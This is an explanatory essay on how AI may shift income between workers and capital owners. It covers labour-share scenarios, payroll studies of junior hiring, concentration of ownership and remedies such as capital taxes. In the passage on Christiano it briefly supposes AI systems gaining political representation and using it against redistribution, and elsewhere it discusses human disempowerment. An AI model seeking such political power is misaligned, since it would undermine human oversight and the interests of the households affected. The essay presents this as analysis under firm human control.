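Company accounts show how AI firms and their suppliers divide the money that customers pay. To find out what happens to workers, we need data on pay and jobs, and we have to distinguish the labour share from labour income, the total amount that people receive for working:

labour income = labour share × national income.

Suppose national income is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers earn 60. If AI raises national income to 132.4 and the labour share falls by about a quarter, to 45.3%, workers still earn 60.

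### Three scenarios for 2030

These figures are close to a forecast from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios, which are called modest, substantial and extreme.

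The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI can do some of their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, does work that AI doesn't affect. The amount of work that moves from people to machines is

tasks AI can do × share of them that firms give to AI × share done without a worker × (1 − new human tasks per automated task).

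In the extreme scenario this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1, or 27% of all the work people do. In the modest scenario it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that moves to machines | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
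| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Total labour income hardly changes in any scenario, but in the extreme one a great deal of it moves between workers. If national income without AI is 100, it divides roughly as follows:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
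|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| Other workers | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 132.4 |

Other workers gain almost exactly what cognitive workers lose, and owners of capital receive all the growth.

Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in this scenario. Employers are slow to cut pay, so they lay people off instead, and those people struggle to find a different kind of job because retraining, say from software engineer to electrician, takes time. If pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but wages for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, 24% would be unemployed and wages would be 3% higher. Steady pay is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe, because a fall in demand for their work may reduce employment before it reduces pay.

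The model assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage, so it doesn't make separate forecasts for junior and senior staff. It also leaves out the drop in spending by laid-off workers, which could put other people out of work. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, whereas human-level AI could do all of it.

### Whether labour income would hold up

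Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, says the extreme scenario illustrates his argument that labour income need not fall when labour's share does. When he extended the three scenarios from 2030 to a ten-year horizon, he found that the modest one was the only one in which workers as a group would need a transfer to be as well off as without AI.

This result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres and machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. They also ran the extreme scenario with values other than 3%. The last column is GDP multiplied by the labour share in each case.

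| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | GDP | Labour share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32.4% | 45.2% | About the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +7% |
| No limit | +43.3% | 49.1% | +17% |

If capital is hard to add, it becomes scarce and its owners collect more of the gains. Labour income stays the same in the main forecast largely because Korinek and colleagues chose 3%. They chose this fairly high value because investors around the world can finance compute, and companies can build it within a year or two.

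The ten-year version is also weak because robots might learn, in that time, the physical work that is supposed to employ displaced office workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model does not include rapid progress in robotics.

Restoring cognitive workers' total pay in the extreme scenario would take about 9% of GDP. Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than that figure makes it seem. An accountant can retire while a young person chooses nursing over accounting, so the accountant doesn't have to retrain and neither becomes unemployed. Tabarrok would also move taxes from wages to spending. If workers do 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax moved this way saves them 55 cents, because they pay a dollar less on wages and 45 cents more on what they buy.

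If the workforce adjusts through young people choosing different occupations, losses stay small only if they learn early enough which jobs are disappearing. Someone who finishes an accounting degree just as firms stop hiring accountants has already paid for the training.

### Investment that employs few people

The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to hurt workers even if it replaces none of them (*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, 2026). He writes that a typical large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy, about a hundred times as many as the data centre.

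This matters if spending on data centres reduces other investment. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that it does, because heavy borrowing for AI has pushed up interest rates. Since the start of 2023, investment in computing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP while other business investment has fallen. In the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, mostly because foreign investors supplied the money, but Krugman sees no such inflow now.

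Technology companies may spend more than $10 trillion on data centres by 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than if it were invested elsewhere. He expects those people to compete for other jobs, which would hold down wages, so he doesn't expect unemployment to rise by ten million.

Krugman acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It depends on what kind of investment is displaced. He names housing as one of the main kinds, and a finished house employs hardly anyone, whereas a factory employs people for decades. The calculation also leaves out any rise in pay for people whom AI makes more productive. Krugman's own view has changed quickly, and by June he was less pessimistic about AI's effect on workers (*Technology, Capital and Skills*, 2026). He recalled that David Ricardo had moved in the opposite direction two centuries earlier, when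 he accepted that machinery could harm labourers.

Krugman's argument is also relevant to Tabarrok's. If foreign money isn't financing the boom, capital may be harder to add than Korinek and colleagues assume. The first row of the table would then be closer to the truth than the second.

### What the models predict

The earlier models make different forecasts about who gains within a profession.

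| Model | Junior pay | Senior pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth model | Rises, then collapses | Rises, then collapses | Falls |
| Restrepo's growth model | Limited by the cost of compute | Limited by the cost of compute, perhaps after a boom | Approaches zero |
| Imas's relational sector | Holds up where customers want a person | Holds up where customers want a person | Falls, but stays well above zero |
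| The bicycle model | Catches up, then falls behind | Rises most for people with the best judgement | No prediction |
| Autor and Thompson's expertise model | Falls if AI does the expert part of the job | Rises if AI does the simple part | No prediction |
| Ide and Talamàs, AI that only answers questions | Rises | Falls | No clear prediction |
| Ide and Talamàs, autonomous AI | Falls while AI is weak, then recovers | Rises until AI can solve everything | No clear prediction |
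| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Few junior jobs remain | Rises while checkers are scarce | Falls if owners of capital and data collect the rents |
| Korinek and colleagues | Falls in cognitive jobs if AI spreads widely | Same as junior pay | Falls |

Several models predict that juniors will lose while seniors gain, but for different reasons. In one, AI takes over the expert part of junior jobs. In another, it competes with beginners for routine problems. In a third, firms stop hiring beginners and compete to hire people who can check AI's work. Finding this pattern in the data would therefore not show which model is right.

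Most of these models also describe pay in an economy where everyone who wants a job has one. Real employers are slow to change pay, so a fall in demand for juniors could first appear as fewer junior jobs.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

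From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Total employment in the sample still grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 held less than a tenth of the jobs, and a little over half of these workers were in exposed occupations. The shortfall is therefore about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in national totals.

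Employment of young people has fallen mainly because firms have hired fewer of them, not because firms have dismissed more. Using data on how people work with Anthropic's model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the losses are concentrated where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. Where users mostly work on tasks with it, employment has held steady or grown, especially for older workers.

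Base pay has hardly changed for either juniors or seniors. In exposed jobs, real base pay grew a little more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer, while starting pay grew a little faster for older new hires. The records exclude bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of senior pay in some exposed professions.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

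Education is a more serious problem because exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have harmed graduates' education or job prospects for reasons unrelated to AI. Employment of young workers fell 18% further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for education cuts this difference to 9%, which is only weakly significant. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, exposure makes little difference.

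This adjustment might remove too much, though. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, graduates would lose jobs to AI, and adjusting for education would hide part of that effect. In occupations with few graduates, young people in exposed jobs did worse than others, a difference that education cannot explain.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, so AI or something else must account for the other 17. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* cites Frank and colleagues (2026), who found that exposed jobs were already doing worse before ChatGPT.

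Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2% relative to the least exposed in the payroll sample, but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a national survey. The 2.2% difference is small enough to be chance. The payroll sample contains few very small firms, and its main version excludes new firms, so it could miss young people who found work at start-ups. However, Tucker (2026) found similar patterns by age and industry in US government records.

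### Other studies of jobs and hiring

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

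This is stronger evidence than the American payroll study of how chatbots affected their users, because its data show who used them. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. Comparing users with non-users can also miss a change that affects both, such as a fall in the price of what they produce. And workers who already have jobs can keep their pay even if their employer has stopped hiring graduates.

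Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used CVs and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters' junior employment fell relative to that of other firms, while their senior employment kept growing. As in the payroll study, the fall came from less hiring rather than more departures. The comparison is weakened by the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm already planning to hire fewer juniors may be more likely to invest in it.

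Other researchers blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied job postings and online profiles and found that much of the link between AI and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records and still found a link. The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, so neither result disproves the other.

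Hyman and colleagues (2026) found signs that exposed graduates in California were losing their jobs more often. But when Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 firms in four countries, around 80% of those that used AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

### How well the models fit so far

There is moderately good evidence that demand for young workers in jobs exposed to AI has weakened, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. There is little evidence for the other half of the pattern, a gain for senior workers. Their employment has grown about as fast in exposed jobs as elsewhere, and their base pay shows no clear premium. If judgement or checking has become scarcer, this has not yet clearly raised base salaries.

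Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower junior pay and possibly more people entering the profession. So far, junior pay has held steady and fewer people have entered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating both expert and simple tasks, which would push pay in opposite directions, or that employers haven't adjusted pay yet.

AI can make each beginner more productive and still lead a firm to hire fewer of them, so the fall in junior hiring is compatible with the call-centre study, in which AI helped novices most. With gains as large as in that study, 75 novices with AI can do the work of 100 without it, so a call centre needs fewer novices if the number of calls stays the same.

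### A record low that AI did not cause

The American labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. Output grew by 1.7%, while hours worked rose by only 0.3%. Pay rose by 2.6%, no faster than inflation. Profit margins reached a record.

This decline looks like what many of the models predict, but it is too early for AI to be the main cause. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the figures came largely from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) also dates the decline to well before the AI boom.

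The assumptions behind the three scenarios also imply a small effect so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with or do 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, so AI was involved in only 1.4% of all work. Even if it had done all of this without people and nobody had gained new tasks, the labour share would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

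The official labour share of 52.8% and the substantial scenario's 56.1% for 2030 are based on different definitions, so the lower official figure does not mean that the economy has already passed that scenario. The forecast starts from a conventional figure of 60%. Only changes within the same series are comparable.

### Mathematics as an early case

In most professions, AI still does a small part of the work. It is further along in mathematics, where it has solved famous open problems and a computer can check many of its proofs. If AI's ability alone determined who gets paid, mathematicians should be among the first to lose income.

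For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey may understate their later pessimism.

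The survey recorded expectations, so it doesn't show how many posts have disappeared. People who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. Universities usually hire mathematicians once a year, so even a sharp fall in demand would take time to appear in employment figures.

Mathematicians are also unusual because they rarely sell their proofs. Universities pay them to teach and do research, and use published results to decide whom to hire. Suppose a department has enough students to justify 20 posts. AI that proves theorems doesn't change the number of students, so the department may keep all 20. But the department can no longer pick the best candidates by counting their theorems if AI could have proved all of them. AI could therefore change who gets hired long before it changes the number of people hired.

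Credit for intellectual work is worth money. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Under firm human control, Claude can't collect a salary or a prize for its work, but Anthropic can benefit from the reputation that work earns.

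In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that the goal of mathematics has always been understanding, and that solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

If they are right, mathematicians still have valuable work to do after AI has proved a theorem, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay for it. A company that needs a reliable encryption method may be satisfied with a checked proof that nobody understands. Understanding mainly benefits other mathematicians and students, so funding for it depends on universities and governments. AI may also get better at explaining proofs, as Moshkovitz's use of AI to read a difficult paper suggests.

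### Findings that would tell the models apart

More data on total employment will not help distinguish between the models, because employment could stay high under many of them. The following measures would be more useful.

| What to measure | Possible finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pay in exposed jobs, including bonuses and shares | It rises faster than elsewhere | Judgement or checking is scarce |
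| Junior hiring at firms with different kinds of AI | It falls where AI works alone but not where AI only answers questions | Ide and Talamàs are right that autonomy matters |
| Checkers' pay as AI does more work | It stays flat | Checking is getting cheaper, or many people can do it |
| Pay for physical and care work | It rises much faster than office pay | Something like the extreme scenario |
| Pay in jobs that AI does not affect | It falls as other investment shrinks | Krugman's argument |

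Pay for physical and care work is especially informative because the forecasts disagree about its direction. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, it rises because displaced office workers can't move into these jobs quickly. Krugman argues that weaker investment holds down pay in general. Nurses' pay would be a better test than electricians' pay, since building data centres creates extra work for electricians.

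In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. But other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the three scenarios hardly differ before 2027. In the modest scenario, unemployment in 2030 is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than it would be without AI, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect.

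In the models of Restrepo and of Ide and Talamàs, experts can be well paid until AI can replace them. If either model is right, a senior lawyer's salary today is very weak evidence of what the same lawyer could earn once AI can do the whole job, and steady employment so far, which people often cite, is weak evidence that human-level AI would not do much harm.

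## Trace the income to households and compare remedies

Which households receive national income depends on what people own and on what governments tax and pay out, not only on how that income divides between labour and capital. The most common mistake at this step is to assume that a country's gains reach its median household, the one in the middle when households are ranked by income.

### A household near the middle

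Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of all household-held public shares in 2023. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%.

Suppose a country has 100 households and divides its capital income in the same way. National income is $10 million, workers earn 60% of it, and each household in the poorer half earns $40,000 in wages. AI then triples national income, after adjusting for prices, and everyone's wages change by the same percentage.

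| | Before AI | Labour share falls to 30% | Labour share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Household just below the middle: wages | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Household just below the middle: capital income | $800 | $4,200 | $5,400 |
| Household just below the middle: total | $40,800 | $64,200 | $25,400 |
| Richest household: capital income | $2.2 million | $11.3 million | $14.6 million |

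In the last column, the household near the middle loses 38% of its income even though the country becomes three times as rich. In the second-to-last column, the same household gains 57%. Actual capital income is less concentrated than in the table because many families own their homes, but the poorer half still lives mainly on wages.

A tax of just under 6% on capital income, with the revenue shared equally among all 100 households, would make up the household's loss and return its income to $40,800. A 20% tax would bring its income to about $78,000. Both figures assume that the tax doesn't shrink the economy.

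### When more capital helps workers

How far labour's share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how much firms switch between the two when their relative prices change. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, extra capital soon loses its value. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains nothing from another hammer, but it would pay well for another worker. When the elasticity is high, machines can replace workers, so owners can keep adding machines without lowering the return on each one.

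If capital per worker grows by a factor g, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

g^(1 − 1/elasticity).

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker rises 16-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the ratio is multiplied by 16⁻¹ and falls to 0.04, which cuts capital's share to 4%. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio is multiplied by √16 = 4 and rises to 2.67, which raises capital's share to 73%.

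| Elasticity | Output | Capital's share | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 4% | 154 | 6 |
| 1 | 303 | 40% | 182 | 121 |
| 2 | 484 | 73% | 132 | 352 |
| Infinite | 700 | 91% | 60 | 640 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have 16 times as much capital but earn far less from it, so workers gain more than the whole increase in output. With an elasticity of 2, workers' income still more than doubles, although their share falls from 60% to 27%. They gain nothing only in the last row. Restrepo's model eventually gives the same result as that row, because a worker in it becomes worth a fixed number of units of compute.

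Wages can also fall if AI competes with workers for the buildings and equipment that both need. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates what happens when AI expands while the stock of other capital stays fixed. Labour's share of income falls once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3. Between those values, wages rise even though labour's share falls.

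### Estimates for AI

Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, put the consensus range for the elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates come from an economy of trucks, machine tools and office computers, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) warns that they do not measure substitution between AI and workers.

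In an early estimate for AI itself, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland economists Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026, *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*) find an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI hardware and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment. A value below 1 means that more AI raises the bundle's share of income. But the bundle includes equipment as well as people, and AI had a weight of only about 2.4% in production. Their measure of the AI stock also ends in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks alone. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about AI that can do a whole job, though it is reasonable evidence about AI as a tool.

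A low elasticity doesn't protect labour's share if machines take over human tasks fast enough. In Bond and Kremens's model, with an elasticity of 0.5, capital ends up with nearly all income if machines take over at least 2.4% of the remaining human tasks each year. They infer a pace of about 0.9% a year from data for 1970 to 2019. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which machines take over 27% of human work by 2030, implies roughly 7% a year. Their substantial scenario implies less than 2%.

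### Why ownership could become more concentrated

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Raval notes that Piketty's model predicts a rising share of income going to capital only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty's account was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

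They think the elasticity has been below 1 for centuries. Otherwise it would be a coincidence that capital's share has stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries while capital grew enormously. Inventors have also worked mainly on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. So when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which corrected the process. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots would stay useful however many there were.

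Income would then become as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for public shares. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

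Owning shares matters more than total wealth because some kinds of capital will gain more than others. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The land under it may not help much either, since the median American house price, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

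Small investors also have trouble buying into the newest companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and their owners are mostly founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell was less worried about this in the June 2026 conversation with Patel, saying that private companies were still well under 20% of the market and that he expected buying a stake in the whole economy to keep getting easier. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

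Different saving habits would widen the gaps further. Suppose two families each own $1 million that earns 10% a year. One reinvests all its earnings, and the other spends half. After 30 years the first has $17.4 million and the second has $4.3 million. Today the second family's children could catch up by working, but under full automation their wages would add little to their wealth.

### Christiano's earlier version

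Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which whoever controls resources today also controls what they produce tomorrow. Impatient owners spend their share, so patient owners end up with nearly everything. After that the division hardly changes, and someone with 1% of the world's resources keeps 1% for a very long time.

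History has not worked like this. Christiano's explanation is that people have been the most important resource, and investors cannot accumulate people. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world income, because most income is wages. Governments tax and redistribute some of that 0.3%. Owners also die, and their heirs or managers have different goals.

Machine intelligence could weaken all these checks. Someone who owns 1% of the machines also collects 1% of what machine workers earn, and an AI manager could pursue a dead owner's aims indefinitely. Christiano also expected AI systems to gain political representation and use it against redistribution. Firm human control would prevent AI systems from gaining that power, so governments could still choose to use taxation as a check. Christiano called the whole outcome plausible but far from certain.

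### Objections and replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. Unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, it could approach 100% only if capital grew without limit relative to labour. Investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers demand. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. If savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns ever drop below that, investors would stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

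Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that such models miss the point, because Trammell and Patel describe a world in which capital has already replaced labour. His reply is fair about the end point, but Albrecht doubts whether the economy gets there. How far it gets matters to the household near the middle, which had a large gain at a capital share of 70% and a large loss at 90%.

A robot's owner decides whom it works for, so ownership would matter even if AI could do everything. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why it would, since everyone could then have everything they want without owning a robot. Mowshowitz points out that people with neither wages nor capital can still starve while prices fall and quality rises.

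Thompson also finds it implausible that such powerful AI would stay under human control and today's property law. The scenario assumes human control, but it doesn't assume that property law stays the same. If voters rewrote the law to share out the machines, they would be redistributing capital, much as Trammell and Patel want. Finally, Thompson objects that people will still pay for human company and human-made things. Imas makes the same argument less confidently.

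Mowshowitz's own criticism is that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that people keep owning the capital, that they stay in control, and that governments protect private fortunes of any size forever. The first two assumptions hold if humans stay firmly in control. The third is doubtful, since taxing wealth heavily would mean not fully protecting those fortunes. Mowshowitz also sees nothing wrong with some people owning galaxies if everyone else lives very well, and worries instead that the rich could turn their wealth into political power. Patel considers the inequality itself hard to justify.

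### Which people hold control

Human control of AI could mean control by a whole electorate, a company's board or one ruler. In each case, most households would have no direct say over the AI, so their income would depend on whether those in charge had a reason to share.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies would get no return from investing in people if AI earned the money instead. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies treat workers well because they need them. A shop that parents prefer for its human staff would also suffer, because parents without an income could not pay its prices.

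Drago and Laine's model is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Economists call this pattern the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it doesn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

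*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same argument about taxes, security forces and the work of running the legal system, all of which citizens provide to the state. If AI supplied all three, citizens would lose several kinds of influence at about the same time.

But rentier states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute welfare states like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt.

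Democracies have done better. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain periods or places.

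People can also have political influence for reasons other than their usefulness to the economy. Retired people do little paid work, but governments still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Human-level AI covers only intellectual work, so a state might still need nurses, builders and soldiers for years after it stopped needing lawyers.

Trammell and Patel propose another source of influence, the power to do great damage, which ordinary people may keep even when nobody needs their labour. This seems a poor foundation for anyone's income. In a comment on their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to keep fewer people around.

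The record of oil states supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. A windfall tends to entrench whoever already holds power, so the institutions a country has when AI arrives matter a lot. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so Norway's success doesn't prove that elections would be enough.

### What the remedies tax or share

| Remedy | Where the money comes from | Main cost | Weak point |
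|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Wealth or the income from it | Less investment | Owners can invest abroad |
| Consumption tax | Spending | Higher prices in shops | Ownership stays concentrated |
| Land and resource tax | Land, minerals and the like | Little lost output | Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income |
| Universal income | Any tax, paid out equally | About $4 trillion a year for $12,000 per American | A later government can cut it |
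| Public ownership of compute | Income from chips and data centres | Constant replacement of old chips | Pays well only while compute is scarce |
| Broad shareholding | Company profits | A large purchase before it pays much | The fund may miss the winning companies |
| Rules that require human work | Buyers, through higher prices | Wasted time and lower output | Only the people in protected jobs gain |

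The remedies also serve different aims. In the example, preventing the household near the middle from losing income took about 5% of national income. Limiting the gap between that household and the richest one would take far more, and some of these remedies could not do it however high the rate.

### Taxes on capital, spending and land

Albrecht argues that a capital tax eventually hurts workers. Suppose output is 100, workers earn 60, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, and savers refuse to invest for less than 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, investments must earn 10% before tax. Only the most profitable ones do, so the economy gradually loses much of its capital. If we ignore depreciation, output falls to 63 and wages to 38. The tax raises 13, so even if workers receive all of it, they end up with about 51 instead of 60.

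This argument is strongest while workers still depend on machines. Once wages are a tiny part of income, a tax that lowers them takes little from workers, who get most of their income from the transfer. The tax still slows growth. Bond and Kremens compare it with slowing automation, requiring each policy to keep the same share of national income for workers. Suppose that share is 30% and machines in a fully automated economy earn 20% a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plausible values for the other parameters, their formulas give growth of 6.8% a year with no policy, 3.8% with the tax and 1.7% if the government slows automation.

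A heavy capital tax would hurt workers most now and help them most later, when they may lack the influence to get it passed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates its warning about rentier states by listing Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. A legislature could also pass a tax now that takes effect only if labour's share of income falls below some level, although a later legislature could repeal it.

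Investors can escape a national tax by putting new money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, the investor has twice as much capital there as in the first country after about ten years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. They therefore want governments to agree on a common tax, but admit that this will be hard because a country that stayed out could soon outgrow the rest.

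They would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it does less to discourage saving. Mowshowitz doubts that the tax would raise much if medicine lets the very rich live indefinitely.

The economist Tom Holden prefers to tax consumption because he thinks what people consume matters more than what they own. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, would discourage neither saving nor spending in an economy that runs on capital alone. But at a rate of 20%, someone who earns $1 billion and spends $10 million would pay only $2 million. They would use the rest to buy companies, along with whatever influence comes with them.

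Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it doesn't make it disappear. A tax on it can raise at most what natural resources earn, which is about 5% of world income, or more if urban land counts. A tax that took nearly all of that income would just about cover the compensation in the household example, but it would barely reduce the largest fortunes.

### Paying people or giving them shares

Luduvice and Pinheiro simulated a universal income of about $12,000 a year for each American, funded by a tax on AI capital and a broad consumption tax. Low-skilled workers gained, while skilled workers and business owners lost. Output fell, and cheaper hardware no longer led the economy to add AI capital. A smaller scheme funded only by an AI tax raised overall welfare once AI had become cheaper, though skilled workers and business owners lost slightly.

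AI companies' profits could not pay for the larger scheme today. Nvidia's entire profit, at its latest quarterly rate, would come to about $770 a year per American.

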